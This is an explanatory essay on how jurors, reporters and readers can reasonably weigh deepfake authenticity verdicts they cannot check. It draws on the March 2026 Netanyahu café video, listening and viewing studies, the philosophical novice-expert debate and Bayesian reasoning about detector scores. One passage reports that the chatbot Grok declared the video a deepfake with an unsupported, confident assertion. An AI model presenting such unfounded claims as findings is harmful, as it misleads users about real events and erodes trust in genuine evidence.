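# How non-experts can rationally trust authenticity verdicts they cannot check

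## What an authenticity verdict is, and why most people cannot check one

An authenticity verdict is a statement, by a person or a tool, that a photo, video or recording is genuine, altered or made by AI, or that it came from a named source. Forensic examiners, specialists who inspect media files for traces of tampering, give such verdicts in court. News organisations publish them, and anyone with a browser can get one from a detector, which is software that scores how likely a file is to be AI-made or manipulated. Most people who have to act on a verdict, including jurors, judges, reporters and readers, cannot repeat the work behind it. This is a case of what philosophers call the novice-expert problem: how can someone who cannot assess a question justifiably decide which supposed expert to believe? The problem is much older than AI, but generative AI has made it more common because viewers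 now have some reason to doubt almost any recording, including genuine ones.

### One video, several verdicts

On 15 March 2026, in the third week of the US and Israeli war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself getting a coffee at a café outside Jerusalem. Iranian state media had aired reports that he was dead or injured, and viewers of his press conference three days earlier had picked out a frame in which one hand seemed to have six fingers, a mistake people associate with AI image generators. One post making that point drew nearly five million views on X (Chopra, 2026, *What's real anymore?*). Netanyahu made the café video to answer the rumour, and in it he held up both hands for the camera.

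Anyone who looked up the café video that week found answers that seemed to contradict each other. Grok, the chatbot built into X, called it a deepfake (AI-made media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did) and added, as NDTV reported, that "nothing like this real event exists". A post on X that appears in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026) put the likelihood that the video was AI-generated at 78.9%. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, includes two expert opinions. GetReal Security, a detection company co-founded by the Berkeley professor Hany Farid, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound, while two computer scientists at Northwestern University reported mixed results. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how the Indian outlet BOOM sent the file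 to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, which passed it to three independent expert teams. Their verdict was "very likely authentic".

Reuters instead matched the café's interior against file pictures and determined the date from photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted the same day (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*).

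### What each kind of verdict establishes

Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because the verdicts concern different things. GetReal reported that its analysts looked for traces of AI and found none. The WITNESS teams also interpreted their results. Several of their tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, which the teams attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and the jacket. They said the blurred background and smooth skin were probably due to a phone's portrait mode. An examiner's report is therefore a judgement about what the readings mean. That judgement could be wrong, and a fake too good for the methods to detect could have led to the same report.

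A reader cannot interpret a detector score from the number alone. A figure like 78.9% is the software's measure of how strongly the file resembled the fakes used to train it. The text of the post named no tool. Even with the name, a reader would need to know how often files with that score turn out to be fake, and whether compression or a bad copy had raised the score. Grok's answer gave readers less to go on, because it was an unsupported assertion worded as a finding.

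Neither PolitiFact nor BOOM cited a watermark or a signed record for the café video, so the examples of those come from other cases. Google embeds an invisible pattern called SynthID in the images its AI tools make, and a companion program checks for it. EBU Spotlight's *How Netanyahu's office used Google AI to fabricate a Trump Nobel win* reports a positive reading on a picture of Donald Trump with a Nobel medal. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* recounts how fact-checkers at Snopes exposed a false hospital photo of US senator Mitch McConnell in the same way in July 2026. A positive reading supports only the narrow claim that a Google tool was used in making the file, but it is much stronger evidence for that claim than a detector's probability. A negative reading supports very little, because the forger may have used another company's tool, or cropping and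 compression may have damaged the mark.

A provenance credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's source and edits, attached or linked to the file. Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* shows the limits of such a record through an invented murder case. A forger pastes an innocent man's face onto the gunman in real surveillance footage, plays the result on a screen, and films the screen with a phone that signs its recordings. The credential is valid and every entry in it is true, since that phone made the clip and nobody declared a later edit, but the clip still shows the wrong man as the killer. The investigator detects the forgery from other evidence, including a flicker from the filmed screen, a face with less grain than the jacket below it, and the gunman's height, worked out from the camera's angle on a visit to the alley. The police had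 also recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. The hash matched, which proved only that the investigator and the prosecution had the same file.

A reporter who confirms the place and date of a recording checks facts outside the recording itself. This was probably the most useful verdict on the café video, but matching furniture shows only that the room is real, and a false face could still have been added. The café's own pictures of the visit do more to rule that out, provided that one trusts the café.

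Readers easily mistake a verdict that a clip is not AI-made for confirmation that it shows what the caption says. During the same week, an aide interrupted a Sky News interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, because the president wanted him at once. The footage was genuine, so a perfect detector would have passed it, but one post shared it with the words "Netanyahu is dead" and, by Tuquero's account, drew 8.3 million views.

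An expert who finds no sign of manipulation has not shown that a video is genuine. A 2025 video seemed to show someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump called it fake, although one of his own officials had implied that it was real and showed a contractor at work. Farid told ABC News that he saw no evidence of AI. The network still reported that it had not independently verified the video, and it was right to separate the two statements. How informative a finding of "no evidence" is depends on how often the same search would expose a fake, and that rate can fall. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Farid was saying deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built himself.

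### Why looking harder is no general answer

Many people tried to check the café video themselves. They went through it frame by frame and objected that the coffee stayed still in the cup, that a pocket seemed to jump, and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Chowdhury attributes the visual oddities to heavy compression and a jump cut, and the Northwestern researchers read the date on the screen as 2026. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, calls this sort of inspection "poorly grounded forensic scepticism". The viewers were attentive, but they did not know what ordinary compression looks like, so looking more closely gave them more reasons for suspicion.

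Experiments suggest the problem is general. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the largest listening study of audio deepfakes so far, as a public online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments. Each round played one English clip that was equally likely to be real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech-synthesis and voice-conversion systems, and the game played fakes from the systems that listeners found difficult more often than from the easy ones. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked before answering "real" or "fake", and the game then showed them the correct answer. The baseline is a 2021 run of the same game, with 472 players and 13 systems.

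Listeners' overall accuracy fell from 72.8% in 2021 to 68.7% in 2026, and nearly all of the fall was on genuine speech. They correctly identified 72.7% of real recordings in 2021 but only 64.1% in 2026, when they rejected more than one genuine voice in three. Their detection of fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Listeners seem to have become more suspicious while the better fakes became harder to detect. Müller and Choong also conclude that listeners have become more distrustful, but they think people hear the artefacts of synthesis as well as before. This is doubtful, because suspicion alone would have made listeners call more clips of every kind fake and so catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. The results by system also suggest that better fakes are harder to detect, since listeners recognised only 61.3% of clips from commercial voice services, against 75.4% from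 an older family of systems.

The comparison across years has weaknesses. The players were self-selected and skewed young, and some may have taken part both times. The 2026 game also drew some of its real recordings from collections that appeared after 2021, so some of the drop may come from the different recordings rather than a change in the public. The low accuracy itself is harder to dismiss. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, that put accuracy at 62% for audio and 55.5% across all media, where guessing would give about 50%. Their own players were told the right answer after every clip, which people listening to a voicemail are not, and practice still helped only a little. Accuracy went from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who played more than fifteen, and the gains stopped at around twenty.

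In *Spotting fakes*, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions help people detect deepfake videos. They showed 391 people twenty ten-second clips, told them that half were deepfakes, and gave a randomly chosen group a list of tips from the MIT Media Lab on where to look. People given the tips reported checking skin, eyes and lighting more often, and almost none mentioned relying on gut feeling, compared with one in ten of the others. Yet accuracy was 60% with the tips and 61% without. In a second experiment, 32 people wore eye-tracking glasses, and their gaze followed much the same pattern whether they judged a clip correctly or not. The deepfakes came from a dataset published in 2020, so the tips did not improve accuracy even on fakes made with older technology.

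Checking more kinds of evidence did not help with fakes either. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 young adults to judge four clips each of public figures and mark whether they had relied on what they saw, heard or already knew. Participants were right on 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, and equally confident about both. People who used all three kinds of evidence caught 71% of the deepfakes, while those who used one kind caught 82%. The one-kind group covers only 17 judgments and the difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that checking less is better. On real videos, people who used all three kinds did better, at 82% against 62%. Sight, sound and background knowledge may reinforce each other when a recording is genuine, or checking more things may make people more inclined to answer "real".

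Training does not make the unaided eye reliable. Farid, who has spent his career on image forensics, says in the same Iowa Public Radio item that he no longer trusts his own eyes. The checks that work, such as the site visit in the murder story or Reuters' comparison of interiors, take hours and sometimes require access. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026). In practice, nearly everyone almost always has to choose whose verdict to accept.

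### The novice-expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can test another person's claim to know something, and in particular whether he can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The obvious way to test a doctor requires medical knowledge, which the man who needs the test lacks.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) set out the problem in the form that most later discussion uses. A novice faces two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice either has no opinion or does not trust it enough to pick a side, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still be justified in finding one expert more credible, even if that means giving one side only somewhat more credence rather than believing it fully. A general habit of believing what people say does not help, because the two statements cannot both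 be true. Philosophers still disagree about whether anything else does.

A second examiner can check GetReal's conclusion by running her own analysis of the café video. A novice, such as a newspaper reader, is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. A cue is a fact of this kind, one that a novice can learn about a source and that bears on whether the source's verdict is right.

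Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, has many more true beliefs and fewer false ones than the vast majority of people, and has the skill to answer new questions correctly. A person can be widely regarded as an expert without meeting this definition. In media forensics, the skill matters more than the knowledge because every contested file is a new question. Someone who has read everything about deepfakes but usually misjudges them is an expert only in what Goldman calls a weak sense. The definition does not strictly cover detection software, which has no beliefs, but the corresponding test is whether its outputs are right on files it has not processed before. A novice is anyone who cannot assess the question at hand with their own knowledge, however able they are elsewhere, such as a judge who has mastered evidence law but cannot assess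 pixel noise.

Novices may be able to check some of what experts say in their own defence. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot establish from personal knowledge whether it is true. Some esoteric statements are unintelligible to outsiders, while others are clear but still impossible for them to check, such as the claim that the contrast between a cup and a jacket produced the odd pixels. Exoteric statements lie outside the expertise, and a novice may be able to check them, either immediately or later. One example is the claim that the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video match those in a September 2025 film of the same café. PolitiFact printed the two images side by side so that readers could compare them. A statement can also move from esoteric to exoteric over time. "This man is alive" was hard for a distant reader to check in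 March 2026 but would soon become easier.

Goldman then lists five sources of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over the other, without claiming that the list is complete:

- The novice can listen to the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's.
- Further putative experts may agree with one side or the other.
- People in a position to appraise the experts may have done so, including through the degrees and accreditations they award.
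- There may be evidence that an expert has an interest in the answer or a bias towards it.
- Each expert may have a track record of past answers.

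## Whether trust without checking can be rational

Goldman's five sources of evidence are useful only if facts about a person can give a novice good reason to believe what that person says about a video. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, partly because they treat three questions as one. Can a novice who takes an expert's word come to know that a video is genuine? Is the novice's belief justified, meaning that the novice has good reason to hold it? And can cues correct someone who trusts the wrong people? A philosopher can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

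Two imaginary readers help keep the questions apart. Ruth gets her news from an agency and a fact-checking site whose verdicts on videos are nearly always right, although she has never tested them. Martin follows an online host who calls every video inconvenient for his side a fake. Both hear about Netanyahu's café video. Ruth's sources report the WITNESS teams' verdict that it is very likely authentic, while Martin's host says that AI made it. Neither reader can examine the file. If the teams were right, most people would call Ruth sensible and Martin gullible, but it is hard to say what she is doing better.

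### Hardwig: knowledge from blind trust

In papers of 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert necessarily does so blindly. An examiner who concludes that the café video is authentic has the readings from her tools, knows what a phone's portrait mode does to skin, and can answer objections that a colleague might raise. Ruth has only the conclusion. Goldman describes a novice as usually lacking some or all of the expert's premises, being badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion, and not knowing most of the facts that might undermine it. Hardwig infers from this gap that Ruth's trust is blind. He at first calls such trust "at least partially blind", but soon drops the qualification. By the same argument, an expert on synthetic speech who accepts a colleague's verdict on the picture is also trusting blindly.

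Hardwig still thinks Ruth can know that the video is authentic. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, classes him as an externalist, someone who holds that people can have knowledge without having access to what justifies their belief. On this view, Ruth knows the video is authentic if the examiner is right for good reasons and her verdict reaches Ruth undistorted. Martin doesn't have knowledge, because his belief is false. Even when his host correctly calls a video fake, Martin is right only by accident, since the host would have said the same about a genuine video that embarrassed his side.

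This answers the question about knowledge but not the one about justification. The two readers differ only in their sources, and nothing in Ruth's own thinking makes her more reasonable than the other. On Levy's reading of Hardwig, people who trust the right experts are simply lucky. Goldman calls the result a scepticism of sorts, because Ruth has knowledge but no rational justification for trusting anyone.

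A person may also be justified in believing testimony without gaining knowledge from it. *On Living the Testimonial Sceptic's Life* (2024) argues that philosophers cannot dismiss doubts about whether testimony gives knowledge, even if they may dismiss doubts about whether it justifies belief. Someone who holds that view could say that a juror has good reason to rely on an examiner but does not know that the examiner is right. People who have to act on a verdict could probably accept that, since good reason is what they need to act responsibly.

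### A default right to believe

In the 1990s, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley approached the question from ordinary conversation. Burge's Acceptance Principle holds that people may accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. He does not think that people learn this principle from experience, or that experience adds to the entitlement. According to *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006), Burge allows that testimony accepted on this basis sometimes amounts to knowledge. Foley similarly thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us "even when we have no special information indicating that they are reliable". He calls this fundamental authority and distinguishes it from derivative authority, which depends on knowing that a speaker has good information, abilities or circumstances.

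Goldman suspects that philosophers adopt such principles because the alternative looks hopeless. If hearers first needed evidence that speakers are generally reliable, it seems that neither children nor adults would have observed enough to supply it. He is not convinced that hearers are so badly placed. A small child who hears someone talk about the cat can see both the cat and the speaker looking at it, so the child could learn early that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. He does not press the suggestion, and it would do little for Ruth, because she never sees an examiner look at the item in question.

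The entitlement to believe a speaker is easy to lose, whatever its basis. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The listener may believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A reader who learns that a commentator never opened the video file likewise loses the entitlement to trust the commentator's verdict. Burge and Foley can accept this, since they claim only that a speaker's word gives a listener some initial reason to believe it.

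As Goldman points out, a default of this kind cannot settle a conflict between two experts. A juror who hears one examiner call a recording genuine and another call it altered has to rely on what he can find out about the examiners or about the opinions of others. Ruth and Martin likewise each start with a right to believe their usual source, but once each has heard the opposite verdict, the default no longer favours either side.

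### Reasons for thinking that someone else has reasons

Goldman agrees with Hardwig that novices lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion but denies that their trust must therefore be blind. A novice may have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or that one of two experts has better reasons than the other. Hardwig's inference from lacking the expert's reasons to trusting blindly works only if nothing else could make trust rational, and Goldman thinks Hardwig passes over the alternative too quickly.

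Suppose a doorbell camera recorded a man leaving a house just after a burglary. The prosecution's examiner testifies that the recording is genuine because the faint noise from the camera's sensor runs evenly through the face and the background. The defence's examiner testifies that somebody replaced the face, because the compression around it differs from the compression elsewhere. A juror can follow the words but cannot tell whether either observation is correct or how much it would prove.

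Cross-examination then reveals that the prosecution's examiner worked on the file stored by the camera's manufacturer, while the defence's examiner had only a copy sent through a messaging app. It also reveals that the prosecution's examiner had done much better in a test on files whose history the organisers knew. The juror can now reason that greater skill best explains the test results, that a more skilled examiner with better material probably has better reasons for her conclusion, and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be true. These are reasons R*, and the juror did not have to understand sensor noise to get them. They favour the prosecution's examiner but do not prove that the recording is genuine. Goldman does not claim that novices always have such reasons or can easily get them.

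On this account Ruth may be justified as well as lucky. If she knows that three independent teams examined the café video and that her fact-checking site usually turns out right, she has some R*. Martin may think he has some too, because he has seen his host correctly expose a fake, and the host's guests appear with impressive job titles. Goldman would presumably answer that Martin's evidence is worse because he has counted the successes and ignored the failures. Goldman would then be assuming that a novice can tell good R* from bad.

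The juror's reasoning assumes that a copy from a messaging app is worse material for this purpose. The defence's examiner may challenge this by replying that the trace he relied on survives that kind of compression. Because that reply is an esoteric statement, the juror could keep using the cue only by deciding a small question of media forensics, which the cue was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Levy's objection

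Neil Levy builds his objection on steps of this kind. He accepts that the cues tend to distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones, that people do use them, and that people can reasonably hope to gain knowledge by using them. But he denies that a novice could point to the cues to show that she is trusting well while another person is trusting badly.

1. When someone disputes a cue, a novice who wants to go on using it has to answer further questions. Did the experts who agree reach their views independently enough? Did the money distort the work? Were the past successes real, and do they bear on this case? Did the smoother debater understand more, or merely prepare better?
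2. Answering those questions reliably takes detailed knowledge of the field, which the novice by definition lacks.
3. People who settle questions in a field where they lack competence are unreliable, even when they are experts in something else.
4. Knowing that a judgement came about in this way is a reason to distrust it.
5. So a novice who settles a contested dispute by applying the cues does not gain the justification that was missing.

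The third premise comes from work on epistemic trespassing. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the term for thinkers who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. After studies failed to find these effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers lack at least one of these, so they are right only by luck. Levy reasons that if a Nobel laureate is unreliable outside his field, a person with no relevant expertise can hardly do better. Levy calls this a novice version of the same fault, since a trespasser is by definition an expert.

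Trespassing can be hard to recognise, especially on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which draw on the evidence or skills of more than one field. The philosopher Johnny Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan counts him as a trespasser and asks how a novice could know this. Levy thinks the problem is worse than Brennan allows, because climate science uses a good deal of physics, so Happer's being a physicist does not settle whether he is trespassing. Authenticity verdicts raise the same difficulty. Judging whether the café video shows Netanyahu in that café on that day involves examining the pixels, the speech and the room. A computer scientist who builds image generators may or may not be competent to say whether phone footage is genuine, and a novice cannot easily tell.

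In Levy's view, people use cues to extend trust they already have. Ruth trusts her fact-checking site, so she trusts the examiners it quotes. She trusts well-known universities, so a Berkeley professorship impresses her. In the same way, Martin trusts his host, so he trusts the guests whom the host introduces as analysts. He has even considered the fact-checkers' interests and independence, since his host has told him that they take money from technology companies and copy one another. Levy argues that someone like Martin usually goes wrong because he extends trust from unreliable sources, not because he skipped a check that Ruth carried out. Applying the cues more conscientiously would not help him. Levy concedes that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, but he thinks it is the correct advice.

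The objection is most convincing for long public disputes such as the one over climate change, from which Levy takes most of his examples. In such disputes, either the experts honestly disagree, and a novice can hardly settle what they cannot, or one side is dishonest and works to make the cues misleading. The tobacco industry, for instance, paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it takes some expertise to see why that money was corrupting when public research grants are not.

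The second premise is weaker than the others. No one needs to study optics to know that a man in a blindfold cannot see cars. Some facts about examiners are equally plain, such as that one never received the file. Other facts, such as how a messaging app affects a particular trace, do require expertise, and many fall somewhere between. Levy replies that where a cue is that easy to read, the dispute does not last, and "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This is plausible for a controversy that has gone on for decades, but less so for videos, because every contested file starts a new dispute, and a juror or an editor has to decide before anyone knows whether it will last. A plain cue can still help them if nobody has yet had occasion to use it on that file. Levy is probably right about novices who face a practised campaign of doubt, but his argument does not show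 that the juror in the burglary case has no basis for a judgement.

### The charge of radical scepticism

The philosophers Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer accuse Levy of "radical skepticism" about whether novices can gain knowledge from experts at all. In the abstract on PhilPeople, they take him to be claiming that novices who base their trust on general criteria of expertise commit a kind of fallacy. They offer reasons to be wary of this claim and propose another way of looking at the problem.

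In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), Levy replies that the charge is a misreading. He accepts that people can get knowledge from expert testimony and that such knowledge can be rationally justified. He questions only whether the justification comes from applying the cues, as Goldman and his successors hold. He repeats that the cues are ways of extending trust and do not remove the need for it.

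He supports his main point in his 2024 paper, where he writes that extreme scepticism about testimony is unwarranted and that our trust "isn't groundless". He also argues that if people had to show that a consensus formed properly, or that no funding distorted it, before relying on experts, they could never rely on them. Since all sides agree that people do learn from experts, he concludes that nobody has to show these things first.

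Still, the charge is understandable. Levy says that using the cues to decide between experts gives a novice a reason to distrust the resulting judgement, but he also says that everyone uses the cues all the time, often successfully. Both claims can be true only if extending trust differs from settling a dispute for oneself, which it does at the extremes. Ruth extends trust when she believes an examiner quoted by her fact-checking site. She would be trespassing if she decided, from her own reading on compression, that the defence's examiner had misunderstood the trace. The juror who prefers the examiner with the original file does some of both, and Levy gives no test for sorting such cases. Ballantyne offers some help by distinguishing looking into a question outside one's competence, which may be appropriate, from holding a confident opinion about it. A juror who asks which file each examiner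 used and then leans modestly towards one of them is closer to looking into the question.

On Levy's account, then, Ruth can have both knowledge and justification because her sources deserve her trust. Hrishikesh Joshi argues that this is not enough, because laypeople lose their warrant for believing experts unless they see the experts answer even poor objections. By that standard, Ruth could have lost her warrant if no one had replied to the viewers who complained that the coffee stayed still in the cup. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy defends lay trust against this demand. A reader who had to see every bad argument about a viral video answered would seldom be entitled to believe anything about it, which seems a good reason to side with Levy.

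### Whether cues can correct someone who trusts badly

Martin is the harder case, and philosophers disagree about how much can be done for him. Elizabeth Anderson, whose 2011 paper Levy criticises along with Goldman's, thinks citizens can already tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. She thinks the main danger is that they will be unwilling to use this ability, so she recommends more dialogue across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information. Brennan is optimistic too, but less so. In his 2020 paper he argues that novices find Anderson's criteria much harder to use than one would hope, and that people who already hold wrong opinions need them most and are least likely to apply them correctly. His remedy is metacognition, or paying attention to how one forms judgements. Levy doubts that this gives novices what they lack, because people can monitor their own thinking closely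 and still have no independent way to tell whether their sources are any good.

But Martin could notice some things without forensic knowledge. He could ask himself whether he would accept his host's argument if the video embarrassed the other side. He could also go through a few months of the host's verdicts to see whether the host had ever judged an inconvenient video authentic. If the host treats blurred edges as showing that a video is fake when it hurts his side, but treats equally blurred footage of an opponent as proof of a scandal, Martin can see that the verdicts are inconsistent without knowing what causes the blur. Recognising such inconsistency may not require any trespassing, and Ballantyne makes a similar point about Socrates, who exposed contradictions in what Athenian politicians and poets said.

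This limits Levy's argument, but it does not help Martin much. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong with the host's method, but it does not show which of his verdicts are false or that the fact-checkers are reliable. The host can also always say that his enemies really do make all the fakes. At best, Martin goes from being confidently wrong to not knowing whom to believe, and Levy thinks the cues are of little use in that situation too.

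Martin's trust may take him further, because few people trust only one source. He may also believe his sister, his local newspaper, or officials from the party he votes for. When Trump dismissed the White House window video as fake, one of his own officials had already implied that it was real. That gave a supporter who would have ignored any fact-checker a reason, from a source he already accepted, to doubt the president. Here extending trust corrects the mistake, so Levy's description of how cues work is less discouraging than it first appears. It does mean that a correction is more likely to succeed if it starts from something the person already trusts.

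*The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proposes how well-placed trust could begin among novices with little background knowledge. It models the process as reinforcement learning, in which rewarded choices become more likely to be repeated. If trust can grow this way, novices don't need expertise to get started, but they do need the right kind of feedback. Someone choosing between weather forecasters gets such feedback every day, while a juror may never find out whether the recording was genuine. And if Martin's reward is the pleasure of hearing that his side was right, the same process will strengthen his trust in the host.

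Levy would improve the environment in which people get information instead of their technique for judging it. He compares the present situation with the growth of trade between strangers. When buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, governments passed laws and traders set up associations and exchanges that made quality easier to judge. He wants equivalents for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-supported claims. Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield object that this approach calls for uncritical deference to apparent experts, and Levy replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that they misdescribe his view. He himself acknowledges a more practical danger, that whoever manages the signals of trustworthiness, whether a government or a company,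 will have a good deal of power and be tempted to abuse it. For example, a government that could label videos authentic would sometimes have a stake in the verdict.

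## How far a verdict should change what you believe

A source can deserve some trust without complete belief, so a juror or reader who has chosen an examiner or a detector still has to decide how much its verdict should count. Probability theory gives a precise answer, which depends on how often the source gives that verdict for fakes, how often it does so for genuine files, and how likely the file was to be fake before any verdict.

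### The information a video carries

A video, like a verdict, is evidence. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis explains its value using fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals. A signal carries the information that something happened if the signal is more likely when the thing happened than when it did not. A video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence of the bribe because such a video is more likely to exist if he took it.

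Deepfakes weaken video evidence. Suppose a real bribe has a 20% chance of leaving a convincing video, and that before deepfakes an innocent politician had one chance in 10,000 of appearing in such a video. The video is then 2,000 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If cheap software raises the innocent politician's chance to one in 100, the video is only 20 times as likely. Viewers then learn less even from a genuine recording, because they cannot tell it from a fake.

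Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, separates this loss of information from two other harms: fakes cause false beliefs, and awareness of fakes makes people doubt true beliefs. He points out that this doubt can be rational, since it is reasonable to trust a kind of evidence less once it has become weaker.

Some philosophers think the danger is smaller than this suggests. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, accept that deepfakes may make misleading videos more likely, but use a comparison with animal signals to argue that the threat might still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, finds deepfakes much less worrying once we consider the social norms around recordings, and points to precedents in the history of photographic manipulation. Deepfakes probably weaken an anonymous clip a good deal as evidence,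 but hardly weaken one whose camera operator is known and will vouch for it.

### From a verdict to a probability

An authenticity verdict can restore some of the lost information. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence bears on probability, shows how much. It is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability that a file is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine:

odds of a fake after the verdict = odds of a fake before the verdict × likelihood ratio

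The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is if the file is fake than if it is genuine. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files (its false positive rate), its "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

The starting odds come from the base rate, the share of fakes among files of the same kind. If 2% of such files are fake, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, so the probability that a flagged file is fake is about 27%. Counting files gives the same result. Among 10,000 files, 200 are fake, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine files, so 180 of its 670 flags are correct. If half of the files are fake, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

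The detector gives a "no sign of manipulation" verdict to 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine files, so the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The verdict is 9.5 times as probable for a genuine file as for a fake.

| Base rate of fakes | Chance of a fake after "fake" | Chance of a fake after "no sign of manipulation" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
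| 50% | 95% | 10% |

When fakes improve, a verdict that a file is genuine loses value faster than a verdict that it is fake. If a detector catches only 30% of a new generator's output and still flags 5% of genuine files, and half the files are fake, a "fake" verdict raises the chance that a file is fake from 50% to 86%. "No sign of manipulation" lowers it only to 42%, so the viewer learns very little. Farid's remark that newer deepfakes can evade his own older tools therefore matters most for files that such tools have passed.

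Some verdicts have no evidential value. Martin's online host calls every inconvenient video a fake, whether it is or not. For such a video, his verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change your odds that the video is fake.

People rarely have reliable figures to put into the rule. Error rates come from tests on files that may not resemble the one at hand, and the base rate depends on which files one counts as the same kind. Genuine videos vastly outnumber deepfakes, as Harris stresses, so a platform that scanned every upload would mislabel a huge number of genuine ones even with a tiny false positive rate. In the 0.1% row of the table, about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. A fact-checking desk usually receives a file because somebody already doubts it, so fakes should be more common among the files it checks.

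People can also reasonably disagree about the base rate. For Netanyahu's café video, one reader might start with a 1% chance that it is fake, because governments mostly post real footage of their leaders. Another might start at 20%, because a government whose leader had died in wartime would have a motive to hide it. If the detector in the example then labels the video fake, the first reader should end at about 15% and the second at about 82%. Both have reasoned correctly from the verdict. Harris notes that people who reject a label that clashes with their politics may be protecting their side or applying their earlier beliefs about what is likely, and that it is difficult to tell which.

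A viewer should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who became suspicious because of the odd pixels around Netanyahu's cup should not treat a detector's reaction to those pixels as another reason for suspicion.

### Why "90% fake" is not a 90% chance

The detector in the example answers yes or no, but many detectors give a percentage. People can easily confuse a score of "90% fake" with a detection rate of 90%, and neither is the probability that the file is fake.

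A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the files it scores as 90% likely to be fake should be fake. Detectors are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so a developer has to test the scores on files already known to be real or fake.

In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared the confidence of people and machines. They trained 32 detector designs on three datasets, producing 95 usable detectors, and recruited 200 people online. One hundred judged clips from DF40, a standard benchmark that uses YouTube footage. The other hundred judged clips from CharadesDF, a new collection for which volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking from a cup. Each collection supplied 1,000 clips, half of them deepfakes. Each person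 saw 60 clips, while the detectors processed every clip.

People were right on 74.3% of the benchmark clips and 78.4% of the home videos, while the average detector was right on 61.0% and 53.7%. People also had some sense of when they were wrong. On the home videos, their confidence averaged 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. The detectors' confidence averaged 82% and 80%, so it hardly helped to separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

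These averages imply that the detectors were about 81% confident on the home videos but right 54% of the time, a gap of 27 points. Postiglione and colleagues also calculate a standard measure of miscalibration, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is about 10 points for both people and detectors, but the detectors' figure is hard to reconcile with the 27-point gap. The comparison between right and wrong answers is probably the better guide to how much to trust a score.

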